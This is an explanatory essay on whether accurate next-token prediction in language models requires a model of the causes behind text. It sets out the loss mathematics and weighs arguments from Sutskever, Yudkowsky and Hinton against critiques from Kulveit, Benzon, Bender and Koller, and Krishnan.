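# Does Accurate Next-Token Prediction Require Understanding Causes? The Argument and Quine's Indeterminacy Objection

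## What a next-token predictor does, and what is in dispute

A large language model is an artificial neural network trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Given the start of a document, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Some researchers, most prominently Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, argue that a system can predict text very accurately only if it models what produced the text, including the people who wrote it and the events they wrote about. Critics reply that a system could do this with a good enough record of which words tend to occur together. A further objection draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that even all of a speaker's behavior does not settle what the speaker's words mean. If he was right, even perfect prediction of the words might not amount to understanding one definite reality behind them.

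Specialists have disagreed about this for years. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language-processing researchers from that year. Fifty-one percent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 percent did not. The models have improved greatly since then, but the question was about what is possible in principle, which better models do not settle by themselves.

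### Tokens and log loss

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) reports that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 50,257 tokens and that some current models have more than 200,000. The openly released model OLMo 2 has 100,278. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured their average length on ordinary web text at about 4.8 characters.

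A next-token predictor assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. After "To be or not to", it should give most of the probability to "be" and a little to the other tokens. The output is a list of perhaps 100,000 numbers that add up to one. To produce text, separate software picks a token from the list, adds it to the end and runs the predictor again. Always picking the most likely token makes the writing dull, so the software usually picks with some randomness.

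Training needs no human labels, because the text contains the answers. The network gets a stretch of a real document and outputs its probabilities for the next token, and the training program looks up which token came next. The program then computes the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token, measured in nats. If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 nats; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Researchers call the result a base model, a language model trained only to predict text.

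The prediction task is older than today's language models. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English passages to estimate how predictable the language is. Scheibner and colleagues point out that language models are now trained to do well at essentially the same guessing game.

### What "more accurate" means

Suppose that in some context the next token really is y with probability p(y), while the model predicts q(y). Its average log loss in that context splits into two parts:

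−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The identity follows from adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y). The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which depends only on p and measures how uncertain the next token remains to someone who knows the true probabilities. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution p and the predicted distribution q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. In data compression, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains, the divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode text with a code built for q instead of p.

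A small example shows how this works. Say that in a certain kind of weather report the next word is "rain" nine times in ten and "snow" one time in ten. Three predictors give three different forecasts of that word:

| Predicted rain / snow | Loss if "rain" comes | Loss if "snow" comes | Average loss | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.362 | 0.037 |
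| 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.020 | 3.912 | 0.409 | 0.084 |

The predictor with the correct probabilities has an average loss of 0.325 nats, which is the entropy of the true distribution. The one that says 0.8 and 0.2 loses 0.037 nats more. The overconfident predictor's probabilities are slightly closer to the true ones, but its added loss is more than twice as large, because log loss heavily penalizes giving very low probability to something that then happens. Average loss is lowest exactly when the predicted distribution matches the true one, a standard result that *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) sets out for language models. A more accurate predictor is therefore one with a smaller divergence from the true distribution, averaged over the contexts that occur in the text.

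To speak of a "true distribution" is to assume that a body of writing is a sample from a probability distribution. That distribution always depends on what the predictor can see, so a token that looks random after one sentence may be nearly certain after ten pages. When Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on web text, the loss per character was still falling slowly at contexts of about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off.

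It is also hard to tell how far a given model is from the minimum. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, note that a corpus alone cannot show how much of a model's loss is entropy and how much is divergence, because it records only one continuation of each passage, not the probabilities of the others. The best available figures are extrapolations. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use the fall in loss as models grow to estimate a minimum of about 0.593 bits per byte for contexts of up to 512 bytes (a byte is roughly one English character). Under the same conditions, the base models Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.638 and 0.682. If this estimate is about right, most of their remaining loss is entropy, and the divergence is less than a tenth of a bit per character.

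A small average divergence can hide large errors, though. Arora and Goyal use a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If a model is asked who feared violence and splits its probability evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators, its loss is log 2, or 0.69 nats. All of that loss is divergence, because a human reader has no doubt that it was the councilmen. If such a choice came up once in a thousand tokens, splitting evenly every time would raise the average loss by only 0.0007 nats per token. Arora and Goyal draw the optimistic conclusion that such errors must disappear as the divergence shrinks. But the calculation also shows that a model's average loss must be very close to the floor before it alone guarantees anything about rare cases.

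Accuracy in this sense requires more than calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the tokens it gives a 70 percent probability appear 70 percent of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a predictor that always assigns each token its overall frequency in the language. It is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses no information from the context.

### Cause, correlation and understanding

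A statistical model need only describe what tends to follow what. A causal model also predicts what would happen if someone changed something from outside, which researchers call an intervention. For example, someone with years of barometer readings and weather records can forecast storms rather well from the barometer, but those records don't show what would happen if a child pushed the needle down by hand. A causal model would predict that the weather stays the same, because air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. Mitchell and Krakauer regard compact causal models as the mark of human understanding. They offer a parallel from the history of astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's explanation of planetary motion by gravity.

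Language models do not intervene in the world while they train on text, and Pietsch observes that they also do not use computer scientist Judea Pearl's calculus for reasoning about interventions. Pietsch still argues that they learn causal structure by comparing a vast number of contexts that differ in various respects. Text is unusual data for this purpose because it contains many explicit statements about what causes what.

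"Understanding" needs a definition too. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. The other computes the distance as ½gt², from Newton's laws, and gets only 76 percent right because it ignores air resistance. The formula gives an answer for every time, including those missing from the table, and captures how distance depends on time, which the table at best leaves implicit. Anyone who equates understanding with test scores must still rank the table higher.

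Real tests have misled people in a similar way. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance on a test in which it had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the correct answers. Mitchell and Krakauer report that when the researchers removed those clues, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

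Functional understanding is the useful notion for the question about prediction. It means having and using a model that supports new inferences, explanations and answers to "what if" questions. A language model with functional understanding would have a world model, meaning internal states that track the state of what the text describes and that the network uses to produce its output. None of this implies consciousness. Chen and colleagues treat subjective experience as an optional addition to an account of understanding, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, also discuss it separately from representation and reasoning. They judge that philosophers and cognitive scientists are converging on the view that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. One can accept that view and still think the models understand a good deal in the functional sense.

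### Three claims that people run together

The claim that accurate prediction requires understanding can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The claim may be that any system that predicts perfectly, with zero divergence in every context, must contain a model of the generating process. That process is whatever caused the text to be as it is, including writers' minds. Experiments on real networks cannot settle this, because no real network predicts perfectly. Whether the claim is true depends largely on what "contain" means. A table that listed the right probabilities for every possible context would also predict perfectly. For contexts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary the size of OLMo 2's, it would need about 10^5001 rows, so nobody will ever build one, but a defender of the claim still has to say whether such a table would contain a model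 of anything.

The claim may instead be about training, and say that the networks engineers build, with limited size and data, will form a model of the generating process once their loss is low enough. This could be false even if perfect prediction did require such a model, since a network might get close to the lowest possible loss using many narrow rules, each of which works in contexts that come up often. It could also be true without perfect prediction requiring such a model, if training happens to produce compact models rather than long lists of rules. Testing this version of the claim therefore requires examining trained networks.

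A third, separate claim in dispute is that the model represents the world, rather than only text and its authors. Text carries information about the world through the people who write it. Modeling the moon helps to predict the figures in a tide table, but predicting a horoscope requires modeling astrologers rather than any influence of the planets on human affairs. Most writing falls between these cases, so a predictor that tracks what writers believe and how they express it will also pick up a lot about the world, along with the writers' errors. Quine's argument bears mainly on whether that counts as a model of the world.

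Critics say that language models "only predict the next token". Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, similarly argue that next-token prediction is a method of acquiring language and implies nothing about how a model can use that language. A base model does learn by predicting the next token, but this leaves open what it has learned.

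### Later training

The chatbots and agents that people use are base models that developers have trained further, because a base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers typically start with examples of good responses, then adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer. The most advanced systems are also trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Much of this further training uses reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards whole responses instead of scoring each token against an existing document.

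Training on preferences can make a model's probabilities less accurate. Log loss is a proper loss, meaning that a model does best on average by giving the true probabilities. Rewards and human preferences generally lack that property. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base model and a version trained further on example responses were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained on preferences was badly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern more widely, with calibration getting worse even where accuracy on test questions improves.

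The abilities of a deployed system are only indirect evidence about what prediction alone can do, because later training also affects them. When a chatbot proves a theorem, reinforcement learning may be partly responsible, and when it fails at something, later training may be the cause. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting far from its base version during reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) concludes that one can therefore understand the process as redistributing probability among continuations that the base model already allowed. This suggests that much of the basis for a deployed system's abilities comes from prediction, though it doesn't show how much. Tests on base models, or on small networks trained only to predict, are more direct.

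## The case that accurate prediction requires a model of causes

Early evidence for the claim came from a small network that learned only to predict text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained it at OpenAI on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes. It was a recurrent neural network, an older design than that of today's language models. It read a review one byte at a time, updated 4,096 internal units after each byte and assigned a probability to every possible next byte. After a month of training, its loss was 1.12 bits per byte, which would let a compression program using its predictions store the reviews in about a seventh of their original space.

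The network was trained without labels showing which reviews were favorable, but the researchers found that one of its 4,096 units tracked the reviewer's opinion. Using that unit alone, with a threshold set from labeled examples, they sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3 percent accuracy. Using all 4,096 units gave 92.9 percent, so the single unit held nearly everything the network had retained about sentiment. The best method of the time reached 94.1 percent.

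The researchers then had the network write reviews while they held the unit at a fixed value. It wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!" when the unit was set to positive, and mostly complaints, with an occasional cheerful sentence, when it was set to negative. A network can carry information about sentiment without using it, but here changing the unit's value changed what the network wrote.

A reviewer's opinion is one cause of what a review says, so the network, trained only on bytes, had recovered a small part of the process that produces reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier built on the network scored 95.2 percent, slightly below one that only counted common short phrases. The network also did badly at judging how closely related image captions were in meaning. Radford and colleagues thought it had probably learned sentiment because sentiment helps to predict a review,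 but they said it was an open question why the network represented sentiment so precisely.

### Sutskever's argument from compression

Sutskever drew a much more general lesson. He told Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, that the sentiment experiment had confirmed his own belief, held since OpenAI's early days, that a system that compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it" (Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). They recorded the talk in March 2023, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023).

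Better prediction allows better compression, because a model's average log loss is the length per token of the best code built on its predictions. Compressing something very well often means working out what produced it. A year of tide tables fills many pages, but a short program that models how the moon and sun move the water could regenerate most of the figures. Sutskever thinks writing in general is similar, and that the most compact way to encode it is to model whatever produced it.

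He described text to Huang as "a projection of the world." He said a network that predicts it well learns about people's hopes, motivations and situations, in finer detail as its predictions improve. He gave color as an example. Networks that had never seen a picture could still tell that red is more like orange than like blue, because visual information "slowly leaks in through text." He thought such things were much easier to learn from images, but that trillions of words could make up for a lot.

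Later that month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction could at best match human performance. Sutskever disagreed. He said that to predict the next token well, a system has to grasp "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token." He granted that the network learns statistics, but said that to compress them it has to understand what in the world creates them. He applied this to writers too, saying that people behave as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a system could deduce all of these from next-token prediction.

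Sutskever's answer to Patel also depends on extrapolation. If a network has learned how people's characteristics produce their behavior, one can ask it what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do. No such person has written anything, so the training text contains no examples to copy. Sutskever thought the network could still extrapolate from ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree." Here the claim becomes causal in the sense of the barometer example. We can't draw certain conclusions about a combination that has never occurred from a record of which traits and remarks tend to occur together, but a model of how traits lead to remarks still gives a prediction, right or wrong.

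### The detective novel

Sutskever's best-known illustration is a detective novel. He used it to explain to Huang why GPT-4, which predicted the next word better than its predecessor, also understood more. The novel has a complicated plot with many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the criminal. The text stops just before the name, and the task is to predict it. Sutskever had used the same example in October 2022, in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* He said there that nobody could guess the name without "going deep into the meaning of the novel," and that a very good system might narrow it down to two or three characters.

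The name in the last sentence depends on facts about who was where and who wanted what, spread over hundreds of pages. The wording of that sentence doesn't favor any one name, and a predictor can't have memorized the answer if the novel is new. A predictor that gets such names right in novel after novel must therefore be combining those facts somehow.

The example has two weaknesses, however. First, the murderer's name, like the Winograd sentence about the councilmen, hardly affects the average loss. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, narrowing eight suspects to two lowers the loss by only about 0.00001 nats per token. A defender can answer that novels are full of smaller puzzles of the same kind, which add up, but a network could have a very low average loss and still be poor at solving murders.

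The murder in Sutskever's example is also fictional. The author chose the culprit's name, so a reader who knows the habits of crime writers may do well by picking the least suspicious character and ignoring the clues. That reader would still have a model of part of the process that generated the text, but it would be a model of novelists, and Sutskever wanted the example to show that the system understands the story.

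He also told Clearer Thinking that "understanding" was a "nebulous concept," whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts. In a talk the following April, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding." This is sensible advice to engineers, but it risks making the argument trivial, because if understanding just means predicting accurately, then accurate predictors understand by definition. The claim that they understand is substantive only if understanding has a separate standard, such as the ability to answer "what if" questions.

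### Yudkowsky: predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argued from the difficulty of predicting text. His *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) responds to people who reasoned that a system trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of language models.) Most of his examples rely on a difference between producing a text and predicting it.

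Yudkowsky begins with a list of triples, each made up of the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. A writer can easily produce an entry by picking 89 and 97, multiplying them and writing "8633, 89, 97." A predictor reads from left to right, so it meets 8633 first and has to find its factors. It can't foresee 8633, because the writer picked it freely. Once that number is given, however, only the order of the primes is uncertain, and almost all of the predictor's remaining loss is divergence. With large enough primes, the factoring becomes extremely hard, and Yudkowsky says GPT would not manage it. He argues that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer.

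His next example replaces the primes with a hash, a scrambled string that a program computes from a piece of text. With a good hash function, computing the hash is quick, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by its original text. Someone who only had to write a convincing page could choose the texts first, compute their hashes, and print each hash before its text. Yudkowsky compares this to training a generative adversarial network, in which one network only has to produce output realistic enough to fool another. That shortcut doesn't work under log loss, which scores the probability the model gave to the actual text that followed the actual hash.

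When a line gives a product before its prime factors, or a hash before the text that produced it, the effect appears before its cause. The factors determine the product and the text determines the hash, so predicting the rest of the line requires reasoning backwards from effect to cause. Remembering past lines doesn't help much with numbers that have never appeared before. These examples are therefore evidence against the idea that a predictor could do equally well by remembering which strings go together. They show less about whether it must understand writers, since a program can factor 8633 without any model of the person who wrote it.

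In other examples, the words depend on events outside the text. The results section of a scientific paper reports how an experiment turned out, and a news story reports what happened that day. Perhaps no human could have predicted either in advance. The experiment or event causes the words, so a predictor could do better by knowing more chemistry or politics. Yudkowsky sums this up with an idea he credits to Sutskever, that learning to predict text is learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow." The wording is Yudkowsky's paraphrase; in the interviews, Sutskever spoke of a "projection" and of the process or reality that produced the text.

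Yudkowsky then points out that a person makes an arithmetic slip without effort, but an observer who can predict that slip has to know a good deal about the person, and probably the right answer as well. If the observer were an actress playing that person, she would make the same mistakes on stage without being equally prone to them herself. A writer may also spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, while the predictor has to predict each word in a limited number of computational steps. In the most extreme case, Yudkowsky imagines someone making up a string of nonsense words that ends in "mongo," and a mind that knows the speaker well enough to give that word a 20 percent chance. That mind would have worked out something about the speaker's thoughts that the speaker could not have explained.

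He agrees with Sutskever that the training task rewards modeling what caused the text, but he concludes that the task is harder than being a human and that it would be surprising if GPTs came to solve it by thinking as humans do. He also says that GPT-4 was in many ways still less intelligent than a person. His examples establish what perfect prediction would require, but not how much of that any trained network achieves, as a critic pointed out below the post.

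### Hinton's version, and Alexander's analogy with the brain

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and taught Sutskever at Toronto, makes the strongest version of the claim. Asked in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) about the charge that chatbots are glorified autocomplete, Hinton replied that to be really good at predicting the next word you have to understand what people are saying, and "that's the only way." He concluded that training a system to predict well forces it to understand. Sutskever talks mostly about what caused the text, whereas Hinton talks about what the sentences mean. R&D World reports that Hinton also considers large language models the best available account of how people understand language, and that he built a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean.

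CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) describes a riddle that Hinton gave GPT-4 on television to support the claim. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. It added that if he painted the yellow rooms white, the colors might not match later, which Hinton hadn't thought of. The riddle is about what will happen with and without an action, so it is a relevant test of causal understanding. But it is only one riddle, and GPT-4 had further training after learning to predict text.

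In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends the view against people who say that a next-token predictor can't be doing anything more interesting than predicting tokens. He compares training with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a math problem is thinking about math. He also draws on predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. A person facing a tiger predicts what comes next best by knowing things about tigers, such as that they pounce. Alexander expects that a language model also contains a world model shaped by prediction.

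Millière and Buckner make the same reply to the word "only". The reply doesn't show that the system understands, and Alexander says only that its insides "probably" look like a world model. The comparison with the brain is also weaker than it sounds, because a base model learns from text others have written and can't poke things to see what happens, as people can.

### The argument step by step

Sutskever and Hinton usually argue from prediction to understanding in a sentence or two. The full argument needs at least seven premises, and different critics reject different ones.

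1. *Text is as it is because of a generating process, which includes events in the world as well as writers' beliefs, aims and habits.* Almost nobody disputes this.
2. *The text so far carries a great deal of information about that process, and the information helps to predict what comes next.* Those who hold that meaning cannot be learned from text alone think that what matters most is missing from it.
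3. *A predictor whose divergence is close enough to zero must use nearly all of that information, even in contexts unlike any it has met.* The dispute here is over how close is close enough, since a low average can hide errors in rare cases.
4. *No system of feasible size can do this without internal states that track the generating process.* This is Hinton's "only way," and critics who believe that surface patterns and narrow rules would do reject it. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, objected that he spends much of his time in research meetings doing something like autocomplete himself. Formal results on compression and optimal prediction bear on this premise too.
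5. *Ordinary training finds such a system once the loss is low enough.* Only experiments on trained networks can test this.
6. *The internal states amount to a causal model, which gives correct answers about interventions as well as about what usually follows what.* Critics doubt that passive reading can teach this.
7. *A system that has and uses such a model understands the reality that produced the text.* Quine's argument threatens this premise, because it implies that the words may fit several realities equally well.

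If all seven premises are true, a sufficiently accurate predictor that has learned from text understands what the text is about. The examples support some premises better than others. The primes and hashes support premise 3 well, and the sentiment neuron is evidence for premise 5, but only for one simple feature. There is very little evidence for premise 6. Sutskever's example of an imaginary person with great insight assumes a causal model, and he expects such a model because it would help with prediction.

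Sutskever told Huang that the network's picture of the world becomes sharper as its predictions improve, so his argument doesn't need a threshold at which understanding begins. This makes his view more plausible but also harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any failure to a loss that is still too high.

### What Sutskever said in 2025

By November 2025 Sutskever had left OpenAI and was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people," and that he regarded this as fundamental. He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He compared the models to a student who has practiced competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorized every technique. In his comparison, another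 student who also does well after only 100 hours of practice is likely to have the better career.

He blamed some of this on later training. He thought reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, and he suspected that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on. But he also compared human learning with text prediction itself. A 15-year-old, he said, has taken in a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it "much more deeply" and avoids mistakes that models make. He doubted that training on text had any human counterpart, which is hard to reconcile with Alexander's comparison a few months later.

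He did not withdraw the original claim in any of these remarks. In the same interview he described the training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text" and said that training tries to capture it. He had already said at Stanford in 2023 that people learn more from far less data. One can consistently hold that perfect prediction would require understanding and that the models of 2025 were a long way from it.

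It does limit what he can conclude about real networks. In 2023 he attributed GPT-4's better understanding to its better predictions, as though the two would improve together. In 2025 he described systems that had learned from a vast amount of text but still had shallow knowledge, and he didn't expect training at a hundred times the scale to transform them. That gives reason to doubt premise 5, and also premise 4 if a network can predict most text accurately with knowledge that fails in unfamiliar situations.

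## The case that accurate prediction can do without one

Critics of Sutskever's argument can accept that a model of causes would help a predictor. They doubt that a network needs one to reach a low loss, or that whatever model it builds is a model of the world.

### What the loss rewards and what a network learns

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems of people and AIs, replied below Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* the day after it was published. He agreed that text prediction doesn't limit a system to human intelligence, but objected that the difficulty of a task is weak evidence of what a system trained on it will learn. For example, we don't conclude that people are brilliant because they try to predict winning lottery numbers.

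Kulveit called the real problem one of "cognitive economy." Every actual predictor has limited resources and does best by using them where they reduce its errors most, which means modeling some causes and ignoring others. In a string of made-up words, for example, a sensible predictor would put almost no effort into predicting "mongo." Kulveit treated human mistakes the same way. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is to reproduce the process that leads to it, but trying to predict random slips is mostly a waste.

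Predicting the culprit's name in the detective novel hardly changes the average loss. Raising the name's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the total loss by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 nats, which is 0.00002 nats per token over a book of 100,000 tokens. Suppose the book also contains 3,000 closing quotation marks, and the network raises the probability of each from 0.90 to 0.91. This lowers the loss by only 0.011 nats per mark, but by 33 nats in total. That is fifteen times the reduction from predicting the culprit, so a network that can't learn both would reach a lower loss by learning about quotation marks.

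The novel's smaller puzzles matter more in total, though. A network can predict dialogue better throughout the book if it keeps track of who is in the room and who knows about the will. If this reduces the loss by 0.1 nats on one token in a hundred, the total reduction is 100 nats, about 45 times the reduction from predicting the name. That is a good reason to expect a network to keep track of characters, but a weaker reason to expect it to combine clues that the author has scattered and disguised, because that skill helps in far fewer places.

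Another commenter, Ward A, gave the example of a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya. People care about predicting "Kenya", but the loss gives equal weight to predicting "capital" after "the". Ward A was impressed that GPT-4 had come to rival people at the few predictions they care about without any special incentive to do so.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made Kulveit's point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move beforehand, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A system that wins a third of its games has not begun to break it, since anyone can win a third by choosing at random.

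Christiano also suggested that a model might forecast a news story better by predicting, step by step, how a person would reason about it than by predicting the outcome directly. The model would then be copying useful reasoning from people, and that reasoning would lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons it does in people. The model could therefore give good answers about causes without having worked out those causes itself. But it would still be using causal reasoning, and by the functional standard it doesn't matter much who first thought of the steps. Kulveit expected that GPT-4 had learned some of its methods this way and discovered others because they helped with prediction.

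The best answer to Kulveit came from a commenter in a later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, who argued that Kulveit was too concerned with the lowest possible loss. Yudkowsky needed only the claim that training still rewards improvement once a system has reached human ability, and the primes and hashes show that it does. Kulveit accepted that claim and said he was objecting to one step in the reasoning. The remaining dispute is over the strength of the incentive to model causes. That incentive never quite disappears, but an incentive of 0.00002 nats per token may be too weak to affect a real network.

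### Modeling the writers instead of the world

William Benzon, who writes about language and cognition, raises a different objection in *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024). He says Sutskever begins with the "underlying reality" behind a token and then moves on to people's thoughts and feelings, as though these were the same thing. People think about the world, but the network receives only their words. Benzon allows that a network may come to approximate the concepts in writers' minds, "but that's all it can do."

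One can put his point as a chain, W → M → T, in which the world W affects a writer's mind M, and the mind produces the text T. If the world influences the text only through the mind, then

P(T | M, W) = P(T | M)

If a predictor had complete information about the writer's mind, adding information about the world would not improve its predictions. The text also cannot contain more information about the world than the writer's mind did.

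But no predictor knows the writer's mind completely, so it has to infer what the writer thinks, and knowing about the world helps with that. Suppose three newspapers report the same football match. Their accounts agree on the score because there was only one match. A predictor that has read two of them will predict the third much better if it treats all three as reports of one event than if it models three unconnected journalists. Some text also depends very little on anyone's beliefs, such as the temperatures recorded by an automatic weather station.

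Chess makes it easy to see the difference between modeling the players and modeling the game. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every human game. It would focus on modeling the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and would still lose to Stockfish, a program built to win. But titotal granted that predicting Carlsen would take "a brilliant understanding of chess." This is a problem for Benzon's sharp division, because a good model of an expert has to include much of what the expert knows.

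Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, thought such a model could even play better than the players it learned from. If the records named the winner before listing the moves, a user could ask the model for a game that White wins. This might lead to better play, but the model could also produce ordinary moves by White and blunders by Black, since many human games are won that way.

Benzon's objection is strongest where writers share a mistake. A network trained only on geology books from 1900 would predict them best by expecting their authors to treat the continents as fixed. It might pick up hints that the continents had moved, such as matching fossils on both sides of an ocean, but using those hints would lower its loss only where they affected what the authors wrote.

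### The octopus

Benzon allows a text-trained model some grasp of what writers think, but the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller allow it less. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they define form as the observable side of language, such as sounds, letters or bytes. They define meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

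In their best-known argument for this, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and discover that they can send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyperintelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can accurately predict how B will reply to A.

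One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. O can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It replies with the kind of praise B gave to earlier ideas, and A is satisfied. Later a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has never seen a similar exchange and has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller conclude that O's earlier messages seemed meaningful only because A read meaning into them.

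In a second example, they imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, and then asking it to run a program. The training data includes no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. They think it is plainly unfair to expect the model to succeed, and equally unfair to expect a language model to learn what English sentences mean from the sentences alone.

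One weakness of the octopus story is that O reads so little. It sees only messages between two people, who rarely explain things they both know, such as what a rope is. Language models train on encyclopedias, repair manuals and survival guides, whose authors often wrote for people who had never seen the things they described. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, its replies were useless. Chatbots now give sensible advice in such emergencies, although further training after pretraining contributes to that. O's failure to help with the bear may therefore be due to a shortage of text.

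The story also doesn't give an example of a perfect predictor that lacks understanding. If O could predict what B would say about the bear, it could send that reply, which would help A as much as B's own. O fails because it predicts ordinary messages accurately but not this one. This is a serious reason to be wary of judging a system by its average loss, but it doesn't refute the claim that accurate prediction in every context would require understanding.

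Bender and Koller could answer that even a perfect reply from O would have no meaning for O. Their argument would then rest on their definition of meaning, which critics have attacked. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to other concepts. Most people have never come across a quark or a Roman emperor, but they can use both terms and draw conclusions from them. On this account, knowing that a model learned from text doesn't settle whether it has meanings, so researchers have to look at how its internal states relate to one another.

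The conceptual-role account explains functional understanding better than it explains how a word comes to stand for one thing rather than another. Someone could therefore accept that O never learns what "coconut" refers to and still ask how much O could work out about catapults from enough reading.

### Epicycles

For centuries, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with a model in which each one moved around a small circle, an epicycle, whose center moved around a larger circle. The method worked fairly well, although no planet moves like that. In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan argues that language models similarly learn patterns in the data without reliably finding the rule that generates it, and that developers then fix the failures one by one with further training, much as astronomers added circles.

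The mathematics of epicycles shows why a good fit proves so little. If we write positions in a plane as complex numbers, a planet on one epicycle is at

z(t) = R e^(iωt) + r e^(iΩt)

where R and r are the sizes of the two circles and ω and Ω are the speeds of rotation. Each further circle adds another term of the same kind. With enough terms, the sum can follow any smooth closed path as closely as one likes, whatever caused the path. A lookup table is an even more extreme case of prediction without an explanation.

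Krishnan also cites a theorem by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold. Gold proved, roughly, that for some large families of rules, a learner who sees only examples that obey the rule can't be guaranteed to find exactly the right one. The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it requires the learner to identify the rule exactly, however unhelpfully the examples are ordered, while a predictor can have a low log loss with an approximately correct rule. Real text also contains corrections and statements about what doesn't happen, so a predictor trained on it sees more than examples that obey the rule.

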